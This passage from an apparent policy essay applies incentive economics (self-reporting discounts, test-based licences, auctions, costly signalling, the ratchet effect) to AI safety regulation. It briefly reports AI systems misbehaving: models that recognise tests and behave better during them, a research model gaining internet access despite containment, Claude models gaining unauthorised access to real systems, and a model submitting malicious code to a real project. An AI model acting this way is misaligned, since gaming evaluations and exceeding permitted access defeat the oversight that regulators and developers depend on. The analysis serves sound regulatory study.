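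Shortlisting weaker applicants gives them a reason to be honest. If the regulator can take back only 80% of the prize's value, a liar who wins keeps 20% of it. An honest weak applicant therefore needs at least a 20% chance of being shortlisted, or it would do better to lie. AI regulators would often be unable to take back the full value, because a developer that has used a public contract to win customers or train a larger model keeps some of the advantage after losing the contract.

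### Lower penalties for faults that developers report

Developers can also come forward with bad news. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can persuade offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence by charging them the penalty they would face on average if they kept quiet, or slightly less.

Suppose a regulator examines a quarter of 100 companies and fines each offender it finds $40 million, so the expected fine is $10 million. Forty companies would gain more than that by breaking the rule, so they break it. If the regulator offers a guaranteed fine of $10 million to any company that confesses, the same 40 companies break the rule, but they all report it. The regulator then only has to examine a quarter of the other 60, or 15 companies instead of 25. Offenders that dislike risk also benefit, because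 they pay a known amount instead of facing a one-in-four chance of a $40 million fine.

A more generous discount would weaken deterrence. If it cut the penalty to $5 million, companies that gain between $5 million and $10 million from breaking the rule would start to break it. The right charge on the open track is 30, the expected penalty for skimping there. The reward is also 30, so a developer that admits to skimping could pay the charge by handing back the reward.

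In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done. An AI developer may not know that a team skipped a safety test or that a model behaved dangerously during internal use, and having to pay a penalty for every fault it discovers gives it less reason to look. A regulator might therefore offer a larger discount on penalties for faults that a developer finds through its own checks.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted such a discount in 1995. Under its Audit Policy, it reduced or waived penalties for facilities that found violations through their own systematic checks. A facility had to disclose a violation within 21 days, correct it (usually within 60 days), and take steps to prevent another. The policy excluded repeat violations and those that had caused serious harm.

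*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short found that, on average, these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events, such as leaks and tank ruptures, that released toxic chemicals, and that regulators inspected them less often. However, they found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean compliance records. The final version of the paper (2011) adds that firms that reported themselves also improved their compliance with the law.

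The facilities chose to report themselves, so some may have been improving anyway. This matters less if the regulator only wants to know which companies to trust, because a self-report then only has to predict good behaviour. But these self-reports did so only for facilities with good records, and most AI developers have short records.

EPA staff also disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others, while another said she would be less suspicious of a facility that reported itself. An AI regulator should decide in advance how it will treat disclosures, since developers will not come forward if they expect doing so to bring more inspections.

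The violations that companies reported under the policy also tended to be minor, and many concerned paperwork. Companies are most likely to report themselves when they fear that inspectors will catch them anyway. An AI developer might confess to a late incident report but not to a year of neglected safety research, unless auditors had a real chance of finding it. Self-reporting can save a regulator some audits, but the regulator still needs to do enough of them that developers fear being caught.

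### Licences that depend on test results

Testing a model is cheaper than auditing its developer in depth, so a regulator might prefer to base rewards on test results. Suppose a bad model passes a safety test 10% of the time and a good one 60% of the time. A developer pays a $5 million fee to enter and receives a licence worth $50 million if its model passes. With a good model, its expected reward is $30 million, which is $25 million more than the fee. With a bad model, its expected reward is $5 million, the same as the fee, so it has no reason to enter.

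The scheme fails if developers get two tries for one fee. A bad model then has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of passing at least once, so its developer would receive 9.5 on average and gain 4.5 after the fee. The regulator could charge for each try or raise the fee to 9.5. Developers of good models would still enter at the higher fee, because two tries raise their chance of passing to 84%.

Developers can also take extra tries in private, for example by training ten versions of a model, running a copy of the test on each and submitting the best. This helps the developer if the version that does best in private also tends to do well in the official test, as it might if the questions are the same. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the theory of such testing schemes to experiments that change as results come in.

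The theory comes from Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, who studied drug approval. They point out that the standard of evidence affects which products companies put forward. If a regulator accepts weaker evidence, companies run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. A bad product stays out only if

chance that a bad product passes × value of approval ≤ cost of entering.

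The same test can therefore be strict enough for one product and too lax for another. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million by running the trial if approval is worth $100 million, but to gain $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion.

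This is a serious problem for the most valuable AI models. If a licence is worth $10 billion and the fee is $5 million, a bad model must have no more than a 0.05% chance of passing. A test that strict would probably fail many good models too. If a bad model had a 10% chance of passing, the fee would have to be $1 billion, which would shut out most small developers.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) analysed how strict the test should be when applicants respond to it. They found that the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction on either side of a critical threshold, and checked their model against data on drug approvals. In the AI example, that threshold is the point at which a bad model passes 10% of the time. Making the test easier than this attracts bad models, while making it harder fails more good models without keeping out more bad ones, whose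 developers have already stopped applying.

Developers' attitudes to risk can make these calculations wrong, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes. A start-up with a good model has a 40% chance of losing its fee and may be unable to take that risk. The developer of a bad model might ask to be verified because it likes to gamble.

A licence's value can also depend on the strength of the evidence, which solves the problem of repeated tries. The licence starts at the value of the fee, 5. After each test, the regulator multiplies the licence's value by the probability of that result for a good model divided by its probability for a bad one. A pass multiplies the value by 60% / 10% = 6, and a failure by 40% / 90% = 0.44. The licence is then worth 30 after one pass, 180 after two, and 13 after a pass and a failure.

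For a bad model, each test leaves the expected value unchanged, because 10% × 6 + 90% × 0.44 = 1. Its developer therefore can't expect to profit, no matter how many tests it takes or when it stops. For a good model, each test multiplies the expected value by about 3.8. The regulator has to count every test, including failures. Singh and colleagues propose licences of this form, with a cap on their value, for regulators that monitor a model as evidence accumulates.

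### How mixing models defeats a licence

Singh and colleagues call a set of licences obedient if it keeps out every provider that breaks the rules, and feasible if it offers every compliant provider an expected profit. A set that is both achieves what they call the perfect market outcome. In their theory, a provider's type is the pattern of test results its model would produce.

Their condition for such licences to exist is that any mixture of failing patterns must also fail. It is necessary, and also sufficient if the set of failing patterns includes its boundary. Mathematicians call a set with both properties closed and convex, and in the theory of imprecise probability it is a credal set.

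Otherwise, a provider can pass a checklist by combining models that each fail it. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of users. Model A is 95% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, and model B is the reverse, so both fail. A provider that answers each request with A or B, chosen with equal probability, is 77.5% accurate for both groups and passes.

The regulator might not mind this if it cares only about average accuracy, but no set of licences can then enforce the rule. Under any licence, the mixture's expected payment is the average of what A and B would receive. If neither A nor B can expect to recover the fee, then neither can the mixture or an honest single model that is 77.5% accurate for both groups. The regulator must therefore either shut out that honest model or offer a licence that is profitable for A or B.

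The problem arises only because the checklist combines two items, so a model fails if it fails either one. Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can treat all mixtures of failing models as failing, which excludes some compliant providers, or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. If the average accuracy for the two groups had to exceed 80%, A, B and their mixture would all fail. However, a model that was 99% accurate for one group and 62% for the other would pass, which the checklist was meant to prevent.

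Singh and colleagues tested the theory in three small experiments. In the first, a regulator prohibited three patterns of results, and a provider chose among them at random. The provider got a profitable licence when the regulator compared it with each prohibited pattern separately, but not when the regulator also prohibited all mixtures of the patterns.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Singh and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained to avoid this shortcut. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250. After 300 samples used to set up the comparison, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the ordinary model's licence could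 not recover the fee. The difference came mainly from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

In the third experiment, the regulator limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6. It let providers bet on their own fairness without listing the unfair patterns. Providers took part only once their gap fell to about 0.45, so the scheme deterred unfair providers but also kept out some that narrowly complied. All three experiments used simulated providers or small image models, and assumed that providers respond only to expected profit and know how their models will perform.

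### Whether a test of the model measures effort

A licence based on test results rewards a model's behaviour, which may not reflect the developer's safety effort. In the best case, it separates the two developers in the running example. Suppose high safety effort turns a bad model into a good one, which raises its chance of passing from 10% to 60%. With a licence worth 50 and a fee of 5, the diligent developer expects to gain 30 − 5 − 20 = 5 if it makes the effort. The high-cost developer would lose 35 by doing the same and would only break even by applying with a bad model, so it doesn't apply.

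This works only if effort is the cheapest way to pass. Suppose a developer can spend 8 on training its model for the test, which gives it the same 60% chance of passing without making the model safer in use. Either developer would then keep 30 − 5 − 8 = 17, so both would enter, and even the diligent one would stop making the effort. Secret and frequently changed tests would make this training more expensive, but it would have to cost at least 20 for the diligent developer to keep making the effort and at least 25 to keep the high-cost one out.

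Models that recognise a test and behave better during it cause the same problem, even if the developer didn't intend it. Singh and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because it treats two models with the same test results as identical, even if they behave very differently in use.

Tests also reveal little about rare failures. A model that completes 300 independent trials without a dangerous failure could still fail about 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily uses. Some safety effort, such as protecting the model's weights from theft or delaying a release to investigate a warning, doesn't affect the model's answers. A regulator that wants to reward such effort needs deep audits as well.

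### Making developers compete for a premium

A regulator can also compare developers with one another. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers bid by spending money on making their models comply. The regulator bars any model below a minimum standard, pairs the rest at random, and gives the better model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers do not get their money back.

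If the regulator only sets a minimum standard, developers spend just enough to meet it. The premium gives them a reason to spend more. Suppose the premium is worth between 0 and 40 to different developers, with every value equally likely. A developer that values it at v then spends v² / 80 more than the minimum, so one that values it at 20 spends 5 more, and one that values it at 40 spends 20 more.

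In simulations, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a minimum standard. These figures come from applying the model's own formulas to randomly drawn values, so they do not show how real companies would behave. Part of the gain in participation also comes from offering developers a premium, which the minimum standard did not include.

The auction would not reveal which developers are diligent. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a given level of compliance costs every developer the same, so the winners are those that value the premium most. If costs differed, a rich high-cost developer could still outbid a diligent one that valued the premium less.

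The regulator also needs a single compliance score for each model. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's grading as evidence that this is feasible. But the Institute and SaferAI disagree over Meta and Google DeepMind, which suggests that the choice of grader could decide who wins the premium.

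## Reading the signals developers send unprompted

Even when no regulator asks them to, developers delay models, pause training, publish safety policies and let outsiders test their systems. Any of these acts might show that a developer is diligent, depending on what the same act would have cost a high-cost developer.

### When an act tells developers apart

Suppose a developer gains 20 if others believe it is diligent, because customers trust it more and regulators inspect it less. A diligent developer loses 5 by opening its internal incident logs, mostly in staff time. A high-cost developer would lose 40, because its logs contain more embarrassing entries. On net, the diligent developer gains 15 by opening its logs, while the high-cost one would lose 20 and so keeps them closed.

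A donation of 15 to safety research, by contrast, costs both developers the same. Both gain 5 by donating, so both donate and nobody can tell them apart. Raising the donation to 25 doesn't help, because then neither donates. A signal separates the developers only if it costs the diligent one less than the value of being believed and costs the high-cost one more than that value.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out this condition for workers who use education to show employers their ability. Employers in the model learn a worker's ability some time after hiring, so they eventually correct mistaken beliefs about what education shows. AI regulators get much weaker feedback, since most careless developers also go a year without a serious incident. Regulators could reward donations for years without noticing that donors are no more diligent than other developers.

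The condition can fail even when costs differ, if the high-cost developer gains more from being believed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe this problem for a state that wants to reassure its rivals about powerful AI. An aggressive state gains more from their trust than a restrained one, so it will make any sacrifice the restrained one would make. Similarly, a high-cost developer might gain 60 by being believed if that spared it an expensive investigation, so it would open its logs at a cost of 40.

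The developer might also delete the worst entries before opening its logs. If it could do both for 10 in total, the signal would also fail at the original value of 20. Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to check that the logs are complete.

### How signalling wastes money

In Spence's main example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and able workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able workers 1 and the able ones 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. Employers learn no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the higher one costs able workers 0.95 instead of 0.55.

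Education makes nobody more productive in this example. If half the workers were able and nobody studied, employers would pay everyone 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.9, able workers keep 1.05 and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off.

Long safety reports that nobody uses could have the same effect. Suppose each report costs a diligent developer 5 and a high-cost developer 15, and being believed is again worth 20. Two reports are enough to tell the developers apart, because they cost the diligent one 10 and the high-cost one 30, which is more than being believed is worth. But if observers come to expect four, diligent developers spend 20 on reports, which uses up the entire benefit of being believed.

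A menu can reveal safety effort at a lower cost than signals because the regulator can set the lowest requirement that works and aim the penalty at developers that skimp on safety. At the 25% audit rate used earlier, deep audits cost an average of 1.25 per developer on the open track, while two reports cost 10. False alarms also cost a compliant developer 3.75, but the regulator collects that money. The open track's main requirement, high safety effort, also makes models safer. A signal is better if the regulator has no competent auditors or if the signal is useful in itself, as open incident logs would be to other developers.

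### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts signals between states into four categories, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies these categories to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's AI example |
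|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test models |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands best, because a sender bears sunk costs whether or not it backs down. A sunk or instalment cost separates developers only if it happens to be lower for the diligent one, whereas a cost that depends on whether a developer keeps its promise is lower for any developer that does.

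A deposit is an example of a reducible cost. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke a promise. Suppose a developer deposits 100 with its claim to be making high safety effort, and loses it if an audit finds skimping. With the earlier audit rate and error rates, a developer that skimps expects to lose 20, which cancels what it gains from being believed. One that makes the effort expects to lose 2.5. Unlike a donation, the deposit works only if someone can do the audit.

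Quek tested how people react to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. The participants read about a country threatening war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Quek varied the kind of cost and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2.

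The participants judged unnamed countries and were not told whether a bluffing country would have paid less, yet they still found large sunk costs convincing. Observers of AI companies may likewise be impressed by the size of a donation when they should ask who else could have afforded it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, so a regulator can also misjudge how costly a signal was for a developer.

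In practice, a signal usually combines several kinds of cost. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases of sunk-cost signals among the examples that international relations scholars use.

### Promises that a developer can take back

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

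A less diligent developer could have made the same promise without giving anything up, because outsiders could not see how OpenAI allocated its computing power and the company could stop providing the promised share without a penalty. Quek points out that a sender that can stop paying instalments may also need to tie its hands. OpenAI could have tied its hands by letting auditors inspect its allocation records and agreeing to pay for any shortfall.

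The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because its wording tied the 20% to OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If it had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total.

Published safety policies are just as easy to revise. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would publicly acknowledge any such change. In February 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

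A less diligent developer could have published the same policies and revised them just as easily. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but it takes a deep audit to find out whether the company followed either. Still, weakening a policy doesn't prove low effort. A company that never meant to keep a promise has little need to withdraw it, and a company that openly withdraws one may at least regard its remaining promises as binding.

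### Delayed releases and paused training

CSET's study contrasts two companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product, and CSET counts the revenue it gave up as an instalment cost. OpenAI published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model. CSET found this less effective as a signal, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had already pushed competitors to hurry. (Helen Toner, one of the study's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

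But a less diligent developer might also have waited. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experience. If waiting costs 15 in lost sales but saves 12 because a rival's customers discover the problems first, any developer loses only 3 by waiting, however little it cares about safety.

Anthropic made a more unusual decision in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave access to selected partners instead. Anthropic gave up public sales but gained publicity and kept some customers, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the decision cost.

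Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees a routine of scaring people, attracting attention and then releasing the model. He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, initially withheld its GPT-2 model. However, a company that was honestly waiting for better safeguards would also release its model eventually. Outside testers could help distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the safeguards had improved while the model was withheld.

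Other restricted releases are even harder to interpret. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so the restriction is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have chosen. According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were both reserving their most dangerous capabilities for vetted users by September 2026. This may be good policy, but observers can no longer use it to tell the two companies apart.

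OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

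The September pause gave outsiders mixed evidence. It showed that OpenAI was willing to stop, but also that its containment had failed. A careless developer might also stop after a containment failure, if only to protect its own systems, and two idle weeks hurt a careless developer about as much as a careful one. Outsiders also had no independent way to confirm which work had stopped. OpenAI could resume whenever it liked, although it could not recover the lost time.

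The changes OpenAI made afterwards would be easier to check. The company says frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could issue one without warning and time the response.

Checks matter even more when a developer hopes its rivals will slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each keep to a safe pace or secretly race. A company that races gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the time before its rival finds out and g is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. If the safe pace is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed.

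In this model, both companies can keep to the safe pace if the risk of disaster is high enough, however long detection takes. If the risk is low enough, even quick detection is not enough to keep them at that pace. An evaluator such as METR, stationed inside each company, could speed up detection.

### Letting outsiders look

Access for outside evaluators comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, but only if the company can't block publication. Suppose access costs either developer 5 in staff time. At a high-cost developer, the evaluator also has a 60% chance of finding and publishing evidence of skimping, which would cost the company 50. Its expected cost is then 5 + 30 = 35, more than the 20 it would gain by being believed, so it refuses access. If the company can block publication, its cost falls to 5 and both developers invite the evaluator in.

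METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that the company's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The information gave METR a better view of the company, but the approval requirement made its published conclusions weaker evidence for everyone else. An evaluator with no such restriction can publish findings that damage a developer. In October 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published an investigation of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project.

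Access to a finished model also reveals less than access to the company. Chatham House reports that a US executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release, reportedly down from 90 days after lobbying. A developer could agree to this with little extra safety effort, and if every large developer agrees, their agreement does not distinguish them. A request for verification does not distinguish developers either if they all make it.

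Anthropic has also published an account of its own safety incidents, a real counterpart to the incident logs in the example. The Signal calls it the most operationally specific document of its kind from a leading developer. The account followed a report on three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. But Anthropic chose what to include, and outsiders already knew about some of the events. Outsiders would learn more if an evaluator selected entries from the full log.

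If opening the logs would expose trade secrets worth 18, the cost to a diligent developer rises from 5 to 23, so it too keeps the logs closed. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without publishing all the evidence. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. Such rewards would make lying more expensive without adding much to the cost of an honest claim, but he warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to invent wrongdoing or leak secrets.

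### What resignations reveal

CSET notes that some signals are unintentional. When an employee resigns over safety, outsiders learn something the company did not choose to tell them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's dissolved safety team, said on leaving in May 2024 that the team had struggled to get computing power. An employee who resigns publicly also gives up pay and possibly future work, which makes the resignation more credible than an anonymous complaint.

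Resignation counts are still hard to compare across companies. Suppose a diligent developer has 300 safety researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest in a given year, and a careless one has 20, each with a 1% chance. The diligent developer has a 26% chance of at least one such resignation and the careless one only 18%, even though each researcher at the careless company is ten times as likely to resign in protest. A regulator should therefore consider how many people could have resigned and, above all, whether it can check the allegations of those who did.

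Former employees may also have a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Under such terms, the absence of public complaints reveals very little about a developer's safety effort.

### Going beyond the rules to burden rivals

A developer may exceed the rules because it wants stricter ones. Denicolò's *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2008) studies a government that does not know how much a cleaner technology costs. A firm that can adopt the technology more cheaply than its rivals does so voluntarily to show that the cost is low. The government then makes the technology compulsory, which hurts the rivals more than the firm.

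In an invented version for AI, a safety measure costs the leading developer either 10 or 40, and only the developer knows which. If the regulator believes the cost is low, it will require the measure, and the leader will gain 20 in business from less efficient rivals. The leader therefore adopts the measure voluntarily if it costs 10 but not if it costs 40, so the regulator can learn the cost from the leader's choice. If the leader stood to gain 50, it would adopt the measure at either cost, and the regulator would learn nothing.

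The signal can be true even if the leader's motive is selfish, and the stricter rule may be a good one. But the regulator has learned only what the measure costs the leader. The same measure might cost a smaller developer 60, and the leader might skimp on everything else. The regulator should therefore ask other developers about their costs before making the measure compulsory.

Acts that look generous can have competitive motives too. Willison (2026) quotes a 2022 email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

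### Warnings that competitors distrust

Competitors also have reason to suspect a developer's warnings, because the developer gains if its rivals slow down. Axios reported that when Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused it of "fear-based marketing". The two companies were competing for customers and investors at the time.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this distrust between two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. Because they fear losing their place in the race, the labs can get stuck with thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence also makes its rival less willing to trust what it shares.

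To see how much this distrust can matter, suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious danger exists. A lab always warns its rival if it finds one, but it also warns half the time when it finds nothing. A warning then raises the rival's estimate of the danger only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. A rival that slows down only above 50% would carry on. If the rival could check enough of the evidence to cut false warnings to 5%, the same warning would raise its estimate to 83%.

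In the model, warnings are therefore most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. Mythos partly fits this pattern. Less than five months after Anthropic restricted it, The Signal reported that OpenAI had rated its own forthcoming Astra model a critical cybersecurity risk and restricted its most dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI may have acted on its own test results, regardless of what it thought of Anthropic's warning.

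Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the competitors think the technology is more dangerous but barely reduces the pressure to finish first. A developer that considers itself safer than its rivals may even speed up, since it would rather win than leave the technology to them. In this model, a disaster slows the race only if it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading regulators to impose liability.

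## Keeping the menu working over several years and checking the result

The two-track example has so far covered a single year. If a regulator runs the menu for several years, it will want to act on what developers' choices reveal, and developers that expect this may choose differently from the start.

### Why a diligent developer might hide

Suppose the menu runs for two years and audits deter skimping throughout. In the first year the reward is 30, so the diligent developer gains 10 by joining the open track. The regulator now knows that high effort costs this developer only 20, so it cuts the reward to 20 for the second year, and the developer gains nothing that year.

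If the diligent developer takes the standard track in the first year instead, the regulator mistakes it for a high-cost developer. In the earlier example, high effort by the high-cost developer cost 60 and prevented 150 of harm, so the regulator has good reason to offer it 60 in the second year. The diligent developer accepts, spends 20 and keeps 40. It earns four times as much by hiding its type as by revealing it, and the public goes without its high effort in the first year.

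Economists call this the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it in centrally planned economies, where firms held back production because planners set tougher terms after a good year. In their two-year model, a productive firm compares what it loses this year by posing as an unproductive one with what it gains next year. The firm reveals that it is productive if the loss is large enough, hides it if the loss is small enough, and sometimes does one and sometimes the other if the loss is in between. In the AI example, the loss is 10 and the gain is 40.

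To make hiding unattractive, the regulator has to raise the first-year reward to 60. At that reward, the high-cost developer breaks even by joining and complying. If the reward is any higher, that developer joins too, collects the money and goes back to the standard track a year later. The expected penalty needed to deter skimping also doubles, from 30 to 60.

The problem is milder for a developer that cares less about next year. If it values second-year money half as much as first-year money, a reward of 40 is enough, and the high-cost developer stays out. But if the second set of terms lasts three years and the developer values every year equally, hiding earns it 120. The first-year reward would have to be 140, and the high-cost developer would gain 80 by joining. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found the same problem in a model with two types of firm.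 In a single year only the efficient firm wants to imitate the other, but over two years both may want to.

### What the regulator can promise

Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator able to bind itself should offer the same terms in both years and ignore what it has learned. With the reward fixed at 30, the diligent developer joins at once because it gains 20 by doing so and only 10 by waiting a year. Under this promise, however, the high-cost developer never makes a high effort, and the regulator gives up a net benefit of 90 in the second year.

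The regulator promises not to cut the diligent developer's reward and not to offer the high-cost developer 60. The first half of the promise is much easier to keep, because the diligent developer will complain and perhaps sue if its reward is cut, while nobody has a reason to object if the high-cost developer is offered 60. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes this weakness in long-term contracts. Once one side's early choice has revealed what it knew, both sides can gain by rewriting the contract, but the prospect of a rewrite undermines the incentives the contract was meant to create. Protecting only the diligent developer's reward does not help, because that developer would still gain 20 by revealing itself, compared with 40 by hiding.

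A promise of equal treatment looks better. The regulator keeps the right to raise the reward, but it must then pay the same to every developer on the open track. If it raises the reward to 60 in the second year, the diligent developer gains 10 + 40 = 50 by joining at once and 40 by waiting. The high-cost developer joins in the second year if the regulator can raise the expected penalty to 60 by then. The diligent developer receives 40 more than it would have if the regulator had used what it knew. At 30 cents of economic damage per tax dollar, that costs society 12, which is small compared with the 90. The diligent developer also has a strong incentive to enforce this promise.

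Equal treatment restricts only how the regulator sets rewards, so the regulator can still use developers' choices to decide where to send auditors. Governments already accept a similar limit in taxation. Freixas and colleagues point out that a tax authority learns much about each taxpayer's ability over the years, yet generally does not write individual tax schedules.

The regulator could also change the terms less often. In a ten-year programme with a single revision, a diligent developer gains 10 for each year before the revision if it reveals itself, or 40 for each year after the revision if it hides. The first terms would therefore have to last at least eight years, which few governments could promise. Freixas and colleagues note that a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's scheme, and that a planner who expects new information would have to specify in advance how every future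 scheme will depend on it. Laffont and Tirole add that some new technologies are impossible to describe beforehand. These problems also apply to AI. Anthropic kept its 2023 pledge on training models for less than three years, and if a regulator froze safety duties for eight years, they would soon require the wrong work.

It also helps to ask for less information. Laffont and Tirole prove that if firms' costs can take any value within a range, no first-year scheme gets every firm to reveal its exact cost. A firm that poses as one whose costs are 0.1 higher might lose 0.005 this year, because small departures from its best choice barely reduce its payoff, and gain 0.1 next year. A menu with two tracks reveals only whether a developer's cost is above or below a threshold, so most developers reveal less by choosing. The options still have to be far apart. When the cost of effort rises with the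 square of effort, firms can sort themselves into ordered groups only if the groups' cost targets differ by at least δ/α, where δ is the weight firms give to next year and α is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises.

For AI, the most workable promise may be a rule for setting the reward, which leaves the regulator free to change the safety duties. Suppose a new duty raises the diligent developer's cost from 20 to 35. If the reward were fixed at 30, the developer would leave the open track. If the regulator had instead promised to pay 10 more than the average cost of high effort on that track, the reward would rise to 45 and the developer would stay, though the expected penalty would also have to rise to 45. Developers would still have some reason to inflate their costs, but with five of them on the track, one that cuts its cost by 10 lowers its own reward by only 2.

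### When rivals choose a track too

Safety effort includes delay, and the cost of a delay depends on whether competitors delay too. Suppose two diligent developers compete and only one joins the open track. The slower one loses sales worth 25, but the faster one gains only 5 of that because most of the customers go abroad. The table shows what a developer gains from each track.

| | Rival on the open track | Rival on the standard track |
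|---|---|---|
| Open track, high effort | 10 | −15 |
| Standard track | 5 | 0 |

Two developers may both join or both stay out, depending on what each expects the other to do. If both stay out, the regulator may wrongly conclude that both are high-cost. It could avoid this by letting developers join on condition that their rivals do.

Such a condition doesn't help when the rival is high-cost, because the menu is supposed to leave that rival on the standard track. When the menu sorts the developers correctly, the diligent one therefore loses 25 in sales. The reward must rise to 45 to keep that developer on the open track, and the expected penalty must also rise to 45 because a developer that skimps also avoids the delay.

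*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that outcomes can depend on expectations. When the risk of disaster is neither high nor low, the two companies in its model may settle into either keeping a safe pace or racing, and either outcome sustains itself. Even when they settle into a safe pace, a company that has fallen behind develops at full speed until it catches up. A diligent developer that is behind might therefore choose the standard track, and the regulator would wrongly attribute that choice to the developer's cost of safety rather than to its position in the race.

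*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, adds the number of competitors to the analysis. It models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at a wide range of mental work. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms every company, no matter which one built it. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk.

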